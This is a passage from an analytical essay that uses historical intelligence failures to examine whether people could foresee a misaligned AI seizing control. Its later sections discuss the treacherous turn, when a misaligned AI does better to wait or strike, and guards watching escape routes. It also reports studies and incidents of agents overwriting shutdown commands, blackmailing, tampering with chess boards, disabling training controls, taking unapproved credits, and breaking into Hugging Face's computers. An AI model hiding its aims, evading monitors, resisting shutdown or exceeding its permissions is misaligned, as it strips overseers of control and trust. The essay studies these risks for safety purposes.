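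Suppose the defenders could have flown full patrols on 14 of the 251 days between the estimate and the attack. If they had picked those days at random, they would have had about a 1 in 18 chance of patrolling on the day of the attack. Bellinger and Martin thought that a dawn raid could well get through even if the patrols were flying.

Decoded messages offered the best hope of learning the date of Japan's attack. According to a summary of the congressional inquiry in the files of the CIA (1946), intercepted telegrams to Japan's diplomats were the greatest source of intelligence on Japanese plans. But the Japanese navy had not told the diplomats about the raid. In the U.S. Navy's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*, Navy Secretary Frank Knox called the attack a complete surprise and blamed its success on a lack of readiness against air attack. The army and navy commanders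 in Hawaii agreed.

Japan had studied the defenders too. A spy at its consulate in Honolulu reported on air patrols and the ships in harbour. The Japanese planners did not need to know whether anyone in Hawaii had guessed their method, as long as they knew what the defenders did on an ordinary Sunday.

### What the air defences in Cuba were for

In July 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping arms to Cuba on a scale American analysts had not seen before. On 29 August a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed sites in the west of the island for SA-2 missiles, which could shoot down aircraft but could not hit American cities. The US government had to guess whether nuclear missiles would follow.

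On 19 September, the intelligence agencies agreed without dissent in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They thought medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would bring a considerable military advantage, but placing them there "would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean taking far more risk than the Soviets had taken so far. According to the reasoning quoted in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, Lehman's (1962) review for the CIA's director, the analysts believed that the Soviets had not put such missiles even in Eastern Europe and would almost certainly expect a dangerous American reaction.

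The analysts were predicting how Soviet leaders expected the United States to respond, so they could judge the American response correctly and still be wrong about Soviet plans.

John McCone, the CIA's director, disagreed with his analysts. According to his later account, *Soviet MRBMs in Cuba*, he raised the possibility of medium-range missiles on 10 August, before anyone had photographed the SA-2s. On 23 August he asked, in front of President Kennedy, why Cuba needed such extensive air defences unless they were there to hide nuclear missiles. On 10 September he cabled from his honeymoon in France that the defences were too costly to make sense by themselves and seemed to exceed those of most Soviet satellites. He suggested that the Soviets might be planning to stop American planes from looking and then bring in the missiles. When he heard the estimate's conclusions, he replied that a missile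 base would strengthen the Soviets' bargaining position in every other dispute, and that they might take an unexpected risk to get one.

The analysts had considered what the Soviets usually did, while McCone tried to work out what could justify the expense. People might similarly infer an AI's aims from the means it seeks.

His inference was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because the Soviets were already supplying SA-2s to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq without placing nuclear missiles there. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the cables, the CIA's analysts considered his argument but thought other reasons explained the SA-2s better.

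Suppose an analyst gives nuclear missiles a 5% chance and is sure that the Soviets would install SA-2s to protect them. If there were a 50% chance that the Soviets would send SA-2s even without nuclear missiles, seeing SA-2s would raise the chance of nuclear missiles to about 10%. If that chance were only 10%, seeing them would raise it to about 34%. McCone wrote in a memorandum of 17 October (Teaching American History, *Memorandum for Discussion During the Cuban Missile Crisis*) that he could see no other explanation for such elaborate air defences. If he was right, the SA-2s made nuclear missiles certain, but the Soviet record in other countries did not support that conclusion.

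Lehman pointed to better evidence, which the analysts had underrated. The Soviets were building much faster in Cuba than in their earlier aid programmes, and very probably had their own soldiers manning the sites. The Soviet reputation for caution was also out of date, since Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrols for Indonesia that summer during its conflict with the Netherlands, an American ally.

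Colleagues had other reasons to discount McCone. He had proposed faking an attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro, according to *Photo Gap Delayed Discovery*, and Under Secretary of State George Ball thought him "too hard-line and suspicious".

On 14 October a U-2 met no resistance as it photographed medium-range missile sites near San Cristóbal in western Cuba. Lehman found that two groups of SA-2 sites surrounded the areas the Soviets had chosen for nuclear missiles, as McCone's theory implied. But McCone was wrong to expect the missiles only after the air defences were complete. The first large pieces of equipment probably landed on 7 or 8 September, before he sent his cable about costly defences.

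The SA-2s helped to hide the missiles by making American officials nervous about flying U-2s over Cuba. After the loss of a U-2 over China in early September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and others were reluctant to risk another, and planners chose routes that avoided known SA-2 sites. On 4 October McCone complained that no plane had covered western Cuba for more than a month.

McCone's guess came in time, since the missile units had barely left the Soviet Union when he spoke to Kennedy on 23 August. But he could not say where the missiles would go or prove that they were coming, and a president could hardly threaten war over a hunch. The guess was more useful as a reason to keep looking. Lehman credits McCone's pressure with renewing the search for ways to photograph Cuba. Analysts had learned to distrust reports of missile activity there, since the CIA's files held 211 from before 1962,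 all false or mistaken. But reports from agents and refugees narrowed the area, and by about 1 October analysts suspected a missile site near San Cristóbal.

### An enemy who weighs risks differently

Kent defended the estimate in 1964. In the six months to 14 October the CIA had received more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba. He accepted that two or three of them should have made the analysts stop and reconsider, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. The analysts had therefore relied on Soviet caution in earlier crises and assumed that Soviet leaders knew how strongly Americans felt about Castro. He wrote that they missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

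Kent thought the crisis proved that the analysts had judged the American mood correctly and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not. Some evidence supports this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Khrushchev told the Cuban minister Che Guevara in July that the Americans would not react strongly. Whether he made a mistake is more debatable, because although he had to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy promised in return not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

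Kent thought such forecasts could succeed only if the other leader was in his right mind, discussed the decision with advisers, understood his country's interests and was well informed. He said that estimates had been right in hundreds of cases where such conditions held. He suspected that the Soviets were not well informed, because they trusted stolen documents more than what their ambassador could learn from American newspapers and the Congressional Record.

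*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) is less forgiving. Smith finds no sign in Kent's article that the analysts ever tested their assumption that Moscow understood American anger about Castro, and thinks a check might have led Washington to tell Moscow plainly how it felt. The analysts essentially imagined the Soviet leader as a rational Western one who spoke Russian. Intelligence officers call this mistake *mirror-imaging*, assuming that an enemy reasons as you do. Kent knew the danger well, and wrote that the first rule of estimating was to see the world through the other man's eyes. He had little faith in teams that play the enemy. One such team, which included former communists, produced perfect Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

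According to Smith, Khrushchev was very worried about an American invasion of Cuba and believed that nuclear missiles would prevent one once they were operational. If so, the analysts identified his main aim correctly but failed to predict his plan. They thought the missiles would provoke the invasion he expected them to deter. McCone did predict the missiles, but he stressed how they would help the Soviet position elsewhere in the world, which Smith's account suggests was a secondary motive. The analysts didn't have a good idea of how much risk Khrushchev would accept. They assumed they knew his type, when they should have allowed for more than one, as Barro's public does.

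### Israel's theory about Egypt

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. The Israeli cabinet's inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put much of the blame for the failure to foresee the attack on a theory that became known as "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

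The part about Syria turned out to be right, and the part about Egypt may once have been. *Israel's Wars 1947-1993* traces the conception to documents that a close aide of the Egyptian president gave to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The commission found that the conception was in practice obsolete by 1973. President Anwar Sadat had settled for a smaller war, in which he planned to seize a strip of land east of the Suez Canal. Anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side could protect his troops there, so he did not need to destroy the Israeli air force first.

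The conception also shaped how analysts read new evidence. When Egypt and Syria massed forces at the front on an unprecedented scale, Israeli intelligence took the Syrian deployment to be defensive and the Egyptian one to be an exercise like those of earlier years. One intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, which draws on the commission's declassified records. On 5 October the analysts began to have doubts but still rated the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low".

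Israel relied heavily on reservists, who needed time to mobilise. The head of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, had promised that he would always give enough warning of an all-out war to call them up in an orderly way. The commission found no grounds for this promise, but the army had built its defence on it and had no detailed plan for holding off both enemies with regular troops alone. At about half past four on the morning of the attack, Zeira reported that war would begin at six that evening. It began at two in the afternoon, so the army had about nine and a half hours to prepare.

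The commission thought the Chief of Staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of that week to match enemy forces that were ready to attack. He could have done this without knowing what Egypt intended. The defenders of Oahu could not respond in the same way, because they could not see Japan's carriers gathering.

### Whether Egypt knew what Israel believed

Egypt exploited Israel's familiarity with its exercises. It had held large ones before without attacking, so another gave it cover for moving an army up to the canal. From the other bank, an army preparing for war looked like an army on manoeuvres. Egypt also kept the plan secret from most of its own officers. Two days before the attack, at least 93% of them did not know it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. These methods could work against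 anyone used to Egyptian exercises, whatever they believed about Egyptian air power.

It is harder to tell whether Egypt knew about the conception. *Israel's Wars 1947-1993* argues that it did, claiming that the aide who supplied the documents later became a double agent. On this account, Sadat sent him to London on the eve of the war to mislead Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, about the hour of the attack. Egypt would then have known what the Israelis believed, because its own man had given them the evidence for it. But the aide would also have told Israel a great deal by giving away the day of the attack and lying only about the hour, and Zamir rejected the accusation.

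A source's report from the eve of the war, now in the Israel State Archives, suggests instead that Egypt's planners did not know Israel had ruled out an attack. The source said the Egyptians were surprised that Israel had not responded to their preparations, and thought the Israelis might be confident and waiting to destroy the Egyptian army, or might not grasp what was happening. Planners who knew Israel's view would have had less reason to wonder. But this is only one unnamed source, and the report would be worthless if the source was secretly working for Sadat. The evidence better supports a deception that relied on routine than one that relied on the conception.

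### Attacks that never came

Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the Americans had plenty of good clues in 1941 but could not tell them from a mass of misleading ones until after the attack. Kent had the same trouble with the reports from Cuba, which he thought could support or destroy almost any theory. Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), put more of the blame on leaders who receive warnings and do not act on them. He considered some failures inevitable because every remedy creates problems of its own. One such remedy is always predicting the worst, which Kent rejected because he thought leaders would either stop listening or take fright and choose a disastrous policy.

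Famous surprises are a poor sample for judging how often such guesses succeed. People study the estimate of September 1962 because it was wrong, and few remember the hundreds that Kent counted as right. Many of those presumably concerned decisions that nobody was trying hard to hide, so they may be little help in judging forecasts of surprise attacks. The same selection exaggerates the skill of people who guessed correctly. Staff officers routinely describe attacks that never happen, and historians remember Bellinger and Martin because the attack they described did happen. McCone's success is a single case, and a man inclined to suspect the Soviets of the worst would sometimes be right.

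A warning that prevents an attack can also look like a false alarm. In the spring of 1973 Israel saw signs that Egypt might attack, and raised its readiness at considerable expense. Zeira had thought war unlikely, and his reputation grew when no attack came. He may have been right that Egypt did not mean to attack. But Egypt may instead have put the attack off because it saw Israel preparing, in which case the warning was correct when it was given. In both cases there was an alarm and no war, so a simple count of false alarms will include some warnings that worked.

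## An advanced AI that hides its aims

The officers on Oahu could count Japan's carriers, and the CIA had years of Soviet conduct to go on. People facing the first misaligned AI able to take control from them would have no such record, and the AI might take care to show them nothing. They could still reason about it from outside:

1. The AI is capable, so it will usually do what serves its aims.
2. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, in continued operation and without interference.
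3. The AI will therefore probably seek these things, whatever it ultimately wants.
4. People can foresee this and prepare.

If the argument is sound, an AI that reveals nothing still has a largely predictable strategy. Most of the dispute is about whether the third step follows from the second.

### Means to almost any end

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Such a system will try to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, keep itself from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

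In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses that bear on what outsiders can predict about an AI. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so outsiders cannot infer what an AI wants from knowing that it is clever. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue the same means, which Bostrom lists as self-preservation, keeping their final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

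In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of π. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. People might be a threat, and their bodies are made of material it could use.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis for simple artificial worlds. Each world has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent to a new state or leaves it where it is. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent collects as much reward as it can over time. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are best under most reward functions.

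Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off permanently or keep running and settle in room A or room B. Suppose also that it is so patient that only where it ends up matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and "off" has the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, the agent does better to stay on. With 999 rooms, "off" would be best in only one arrangement in a thousand.

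The theorem generalises this count. For any reward function, it considers every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. If staying on leaves the agent at least one other state to settle in, at least as many of these arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost is stuck in a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them differ greatly from the game's own scoring.

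They also define the power of a state *s*:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)).

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, when each step counts γ times as much as the one before. *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The average runs over reward functions, and the factor in front converts a total into a reward per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only take that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

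Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits to their result. It covers only optimal agents in finite worlds that the agents can fully observe, and even superhuman learned systems are rarely optimal. The count gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they did not yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone.

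### From an incentive to a forecast

Something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad (2026) similarly writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

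Thorstad concludes that the usual arguments conflate claims of very different strength. Power may be useful to many agents even if few pursue it, and those who do may stop far short of permanently disempowering humanity. The fear of takeover depends on the claim that many agents would go that far, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise point out that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere.

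Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The AI is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one example with three options, it picks the most certain one 38% of the time and the least certain one 29%. In many decisions, it is also more likely to keep its present desires and to choose options that allow more choices later.

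An AI biased towards options that leave it further choices may still risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an AI that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An AI that commits to a complete plan at the start will probably pull the trigger, all else being equal, because most possible plans begin that way.

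The bias against chance matters for reflexivity because, as Gallow notes, the success of a plan to wipe out humanity may depend on how people respond. If their response is hard to predict, the plan leaves more to chance than the alternatives, and an AI with random desires is a little less likely to choose it. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People picking a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

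Even so, people may be able to predict the first step of a plan without being able to predict the rest. In another of Gallow's examples, an AI sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are 100 prizes and the AI is equally likely to want any of them most, it will wait on the first day 99 times out of 100. If most ambitious plans begin with getting computers and avoiding shutdown, people can easily foresee those steps. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow accepted that an AI is more likely to choose an early step that belongs to more plans, but said that it is less likely to choose one that makes the future less predictable. He did not know which effect would be stronger.

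Thorstad thinks the counting argument fails because developers do not draw an AI's desires at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, for example. Most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, since there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but it is not just luck that he is harmless.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If real AIs would do that, people could easily make them harmless. But if they would recognise that the Dreamland states are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to whether they would resist shutdown. I think this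 is the hardest of Thorstad's objections to answer within the model.

Even the tendency to keep one's desires is disputed. Gallow calls it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without assuming random desires. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about persistence. But it concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size is not enough for a prediction. Barro and Gordon's public could predict inflation of 2 because it knew how much the government stood to gain and lose. If it had known only that the government liked surprise inflation, it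 could have expected some inflation but not worked out what wages to ask for.

### Which kind of power an agent wants

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a modest version of the thesis and shows where it stops being useful. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown aims is more likely to choose the first. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, almost any agent will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

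Most real choices add some abilities and remove others, so their value to an agent depends on its aims. Suppose three outcomes are possible. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the two positions have the following values:

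| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with two good outcomes and one bad | 1 | 0.8 |
| Agent with one good outcome and two bad | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict agents' choices when we know nothing about their aims.

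The thesis is more useful for predicting what an AI will do if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise expected utility to find such power tempting, unless they can do very well without it or would have to give up too much to pursue it. The thesis may help little in predicting what an AI will do in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky.

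People can predict an AI's bid for control most confidently when the AI has a good chance of succeeding, which is also when they are least able to stop it. This is a problem for a sceptic who hopes that people will foresee the bid. A rough guess may still be reason enough to prepare. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

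### Playing against a stronger opponent

The comparison with the chess program Stockfish suggests that people may not be safe even if they correctly guess that an AI wants more resources and will resist shutdown. Stockfish's opponent knows the program's exact goal, all the rules and the position of every piece, but still loses.

*If Anyone Builds It* explains that the rules of chess determine what follows from every position, but neither people nor Stockfish can work out all the consequences. A weaker player learns something new about the position when a stronger player makes a surprising move, but a defender facing an advanced AI may learn from such a move too late.

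A weaker player would do better to change the game before it starts. If Stockfish had to play without its queen and rooks, a competent opponent could win without foreseeing its moves, because almost any plan in chess requires pieces. Instrumental convergence helps defenders in the same way. If almost any dangerous plan requires computers, money and continued operation, people can restrict these without knowing the plan. But the restrictions have to be severe enough, and because the real world has no complete list of legal moves, a capable AI may find a plan that needs none of the things people thought to restrict.

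Stockfish's opponent also has the advantage of knowing that it is an opponent. People may not know this about an AI.

### Behaving well until strong

Bostrom's 2014 book describes a *treacherous turn*, in which a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. If it misbehaved earlier, people could correct it or switch it off. Until the turn, it acts as an aligned AI would. This is pooling, as when the flexible government in Barro's model chooses zero inflation.

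Good behaviour is not evidence of good aims if a misaligned AI would behave just as well. Suppose people give a new AI a 20% chance of being misaligned. If every misaligned AI is patient enough to pass every test, as an aligned one would, the chance is still 20% after a thousand tests. If half of misaligned AIs were too impatient to pass them all, a perfect record would lower the chance to about 11%.

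Instrumental convergence also makes an AI's aims harder to infer. An AI that sincerely wants to cure a disease would also benefit from more computers, and it cannot find the cure if somebody switches it off. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues' results are compatible with an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales. Because so many aims call for resources, people can guess that an AI will want them, but they learn little about its aim when it does.

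Thorstad is more hopeful about language models because they understand human values well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI would take such an instruction too literally. It is much weaker evidence about hidden aims, because an AI that aimed to harm people would give the same answer. Thorstad himself says that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by revealing its plans.

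How long a misaligned AI would wait depends on what it expects to gain. Let *p* be its chance of taking control now, *p*′ its chance later, and *r* the chance that people replace it in the meantime. If it cares only about taking control, it should wait when

(1 − *r*)*p*′ > *p*.

With *p* = 10%, *p*′ = 80% and *r* = 30%, waiting gives the AI a 56% chance of success. If people replace their AIs so often that *r* = 90%, waiting gives it only an 8% chance, so it does better to try at once. Frequent replacement could therefore expose a misaligned AI while it is still likely to fail, but one such attempt in ten would succeed. Frequent replacement would also give an AI less reason to act early if it expected its successor to share its aims.

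Like the strict government in Vickers's model, an aligned AI might set itself apart. It could do so by permanently giving up the means to take control. Developers can also test an AI by staging opportunities for it to misbehave, which the public can't do with a government, but an AI that recognises the test can pass it by behaving well.

### Precautions the AI can see

Suppose people decide to prepare for a misaligned AI without knowing whether they have one. They restrict access to data centres, require two people to approve any large payment and install a switch that cuts the power. An AI that can observe these precautions can treat them as fixed when it makes forecasts, because they stay the same whatever it predicts. They may stop it from achieving its aims, but they do not make its forecasts wrong. In the notation of the election poll, *R*(*P*) does not depend on *P*.

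The AI can also treat precautions that respond to its actions as ordinary facts. If an alarm cuts the power whenever too much data leaves the building, the AI can work out what will happen if it sends more. Its forecast becomes self-referential only when people respond to what they think it has predicted or planned. To forecast their response, the AI must then forecast their guess about its own forecast, as Holmes and Moriarty had to do.

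Suppose an AI can try to escape through a computer network or by persuading an employee to help. If nobody is watching, the network route works 40% of the time and the employee route 20%. A watched attempt always fails, but the guards can watch only one route at a time. If they try to watch whichever route the AI plans to use, they face the same circular problem as Holmes and Moriarty, because the AI can predict their choice and switch routes, and they would then have to predict the switch.

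The guards can avoid this by choosing at random each day, with a two-thirds chance of watching the network and a one-third chance of watching the employee. Either route then gives the AI a 13.3% chance of success, even if it knows these probabilities, as long as it cannot foresee each day's draw. The guards need to know what the AI can do, but they don't need to guess its plan. If they tried to outguess an AI that understood them better than they understood it, it could always use the unwatched route and would succeed at least 20% of the time. Neither method would stop an AI that used a route nobody had thought of.

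The reflexive objection to takeover therefore covers only part of what people could do. They can hinder an AI by preparing for AIs of its type, no matter how well it predicts their actions. To make its forecasts wrong, they would have to respond to what it forecast. They would need to guess this correctly and in time, and the AI may have foreseen their guess.

The distinction is less clear before the precautions are in place, because people choose what to guard based on what they expect the AI to do. An AI that foresees their choice could act before the precautions take effect, or behave so well that people decide against them.

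### The pressure to strike first

An AI can reason about people's incentives too, and it may conclude that they will switch it off as soon as they suspect it. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of pressure in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears the same of him.

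Suppose each side gets 10 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 8 and the victim gets −10. Holding back is better only for a side that thinks the other has less than a one in six chance of attacking. People who think an AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned and attacking them will therefore attack it by shutting it down. An AI that would have preferred peace can work this out and attack before they do. The conflict happens without either side revealing a plan, because each correctly infers what the other has reason to do.

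In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model of war to examine the problem for AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. Two sides divide a prize worth 1. If each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both sides would do better than war under any division that gives each more than 0.4.

They may fail to find such a division if they disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance at 80% and people put theirs at 70%, the AI expects 0.64 from war and people expect 0.56. These add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war of this kind. Either side may also bluff.

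War can also break out when both sides know everything, if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose there are two rounds, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps the 80% of the prize that survives it in both. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now and a 90% chance later. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each round, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the whole prize in the first round. In the second round it can insist on at least 0.72, which leaves them no more than 0.28. Peace is worth at most 1.28 to them, so they do better by attacking in the first round.

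Both sides would prefer a lasting agreement that gave people 0.75 in each round, but the AI would have no reason to keep it once it was stronger. The AI can do the same calculation and may strike before people do. Goldstein adds that some agreements would change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI, and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it, so a stable compromise on either is hard to find.

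His remedies address these causes. Measuring AI abilities better would help the two sides agree on who would win. Limiting how fast those abilities grow would make agreements easier to keep. In the example, if the AI's chance of winning stayed at 10%, people could expect 0.72 from war in each round and the AI 0.08, so an agreement that gave people 0.75 could last. Limiting growth would also give a misaligned AI less reason to wait.

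Other proposals aim to keep a war from escalating. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no territory or civilians of their own to protect, so Goldstein suggests creating such boundaries, perhaps by giving AIs a physical state in a place like Antarctica. He also suggests building AIs with a wide range of designs, to make it harder for them to act together against people.

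Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and misaligned AIs would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This would happen in the earlier example if attacking a side that held back were worth 12 instead of 8. Reassurance would then be useless, because each side would attack even if it were sure the other would not. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that both sides could profit from trade and would lose that profit by fighting. If future trade were worth another 5 to each side, holding back would be worth 15 and attacking 12.

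The same rights would give a patient misaligned AI a lawful way to gather resources for a later attack. The remedy also depends on each side having something the other cannot simply take. Goldstein excludes AIs vastly stronger than people, because people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an ant-hill. Trade and treaties could therefore keep the peace only while the two sides were roughly matched, unless people used that time to secure protections that a stronger AI could not remove.

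## How well the behaviour of present AI models can be guessed

Nobody has yet faced an AI able to take control from people, but companies already use language models as *agents*, which run commands, edit files and work on long tasks with little supervision. Researchers can therefore check guesses about how these agents behave. Since 2025 they have tried to predict what models will do from what would be useful to the models, from the models' past behaviour and from trial runs of copies. A harder test came in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and several well-informed observers at first misjudged why.

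### Whether models take a useful shortcut

If the instrumental convergence thesis holds for present models, they should tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. Early experiments seemed to show this. In Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of 2025, models working for fictional companies blackmailed people and leaked information. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told models to shut down halfway through a set of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another test, agents playing chess against Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when they were told in the prompt that they could not win by normal play.

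Many of these results depended on the prompts and scenarios used. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) report in *Instrumental Choices* that a later analysis traced much of the resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions, and that models' behaviour in Anthropic's scenarios changed with cues about whether the scenarios were tests. They describe Yufei He and colleagues' 2025 test of instrumental goals as narrow, and say that it mixes what models can do with what they tend to choose.

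The wording of a prompt can matter more than the incentive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) simulated two agents that were running out of energy and could each share what they had or attack the other. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials with the default prompt, but in 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. The four other models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, never attacked under either prompt. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per setting, so the difference may be five attacks against one.

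Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to remove such pressure from the prompt. They gave ten models ordinary office work on a computer, with an approved way to do each task and a shortcut that company rules usually forbade. In one task, an agent must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it can save a training run by disabling the controls that are about to end it. Each model did seven tasks in eight versions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs across the ten models. Software checked the state of the machine to see whether the agent had used the shortcut.

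Agents took it in 5.1% of runs. The versions differed as follows.

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The approved way no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The prompt calls success critical | 0.0 |
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful | −7.6 |

The shortcut's usefulness clearly affected whether agents took it, as instrumental convergence implies. But when the shortcut was the only way to finish, agents still did not take it in 173 of 210 runs. Gallow's warning that "more likely" does not mean "likely" applies here, since an observer who expected every agent to do what its task rewarded would have been wrong in about four out of five of those runs.

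The observer would have guessed more accurately by asking which model it was. Two Gemini models took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, while the other eight models did so in 2.2%. When the approved method failed in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. This record is reassuring about a single agent but much less so about a large number of them, because the true rate could still be nearly 2%. A company that started 10,000 agents could then have almost 200 that broke the rules. The tasks were also short and had no real users, and the researchers recorded only what the agents did, so the agents' motives are unknown.

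### Models as forecasters of models

The easiest way to predict a model's behaviour would be to ask it. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, and took the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this more broadly, using nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve models, counting three large ones twice because they ran both with and without extra reasoning.

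Each test covers many situations, and the forecaster predicts how often the model will behave in a certain way in each. One test, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the forecasts track the rates perfectly and 0 if they have no relation to them.

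| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's past behaviour, which the model itself reads | 0.19 |
| The same record, which another model reads | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, with the model asked about itself | 0.24 |
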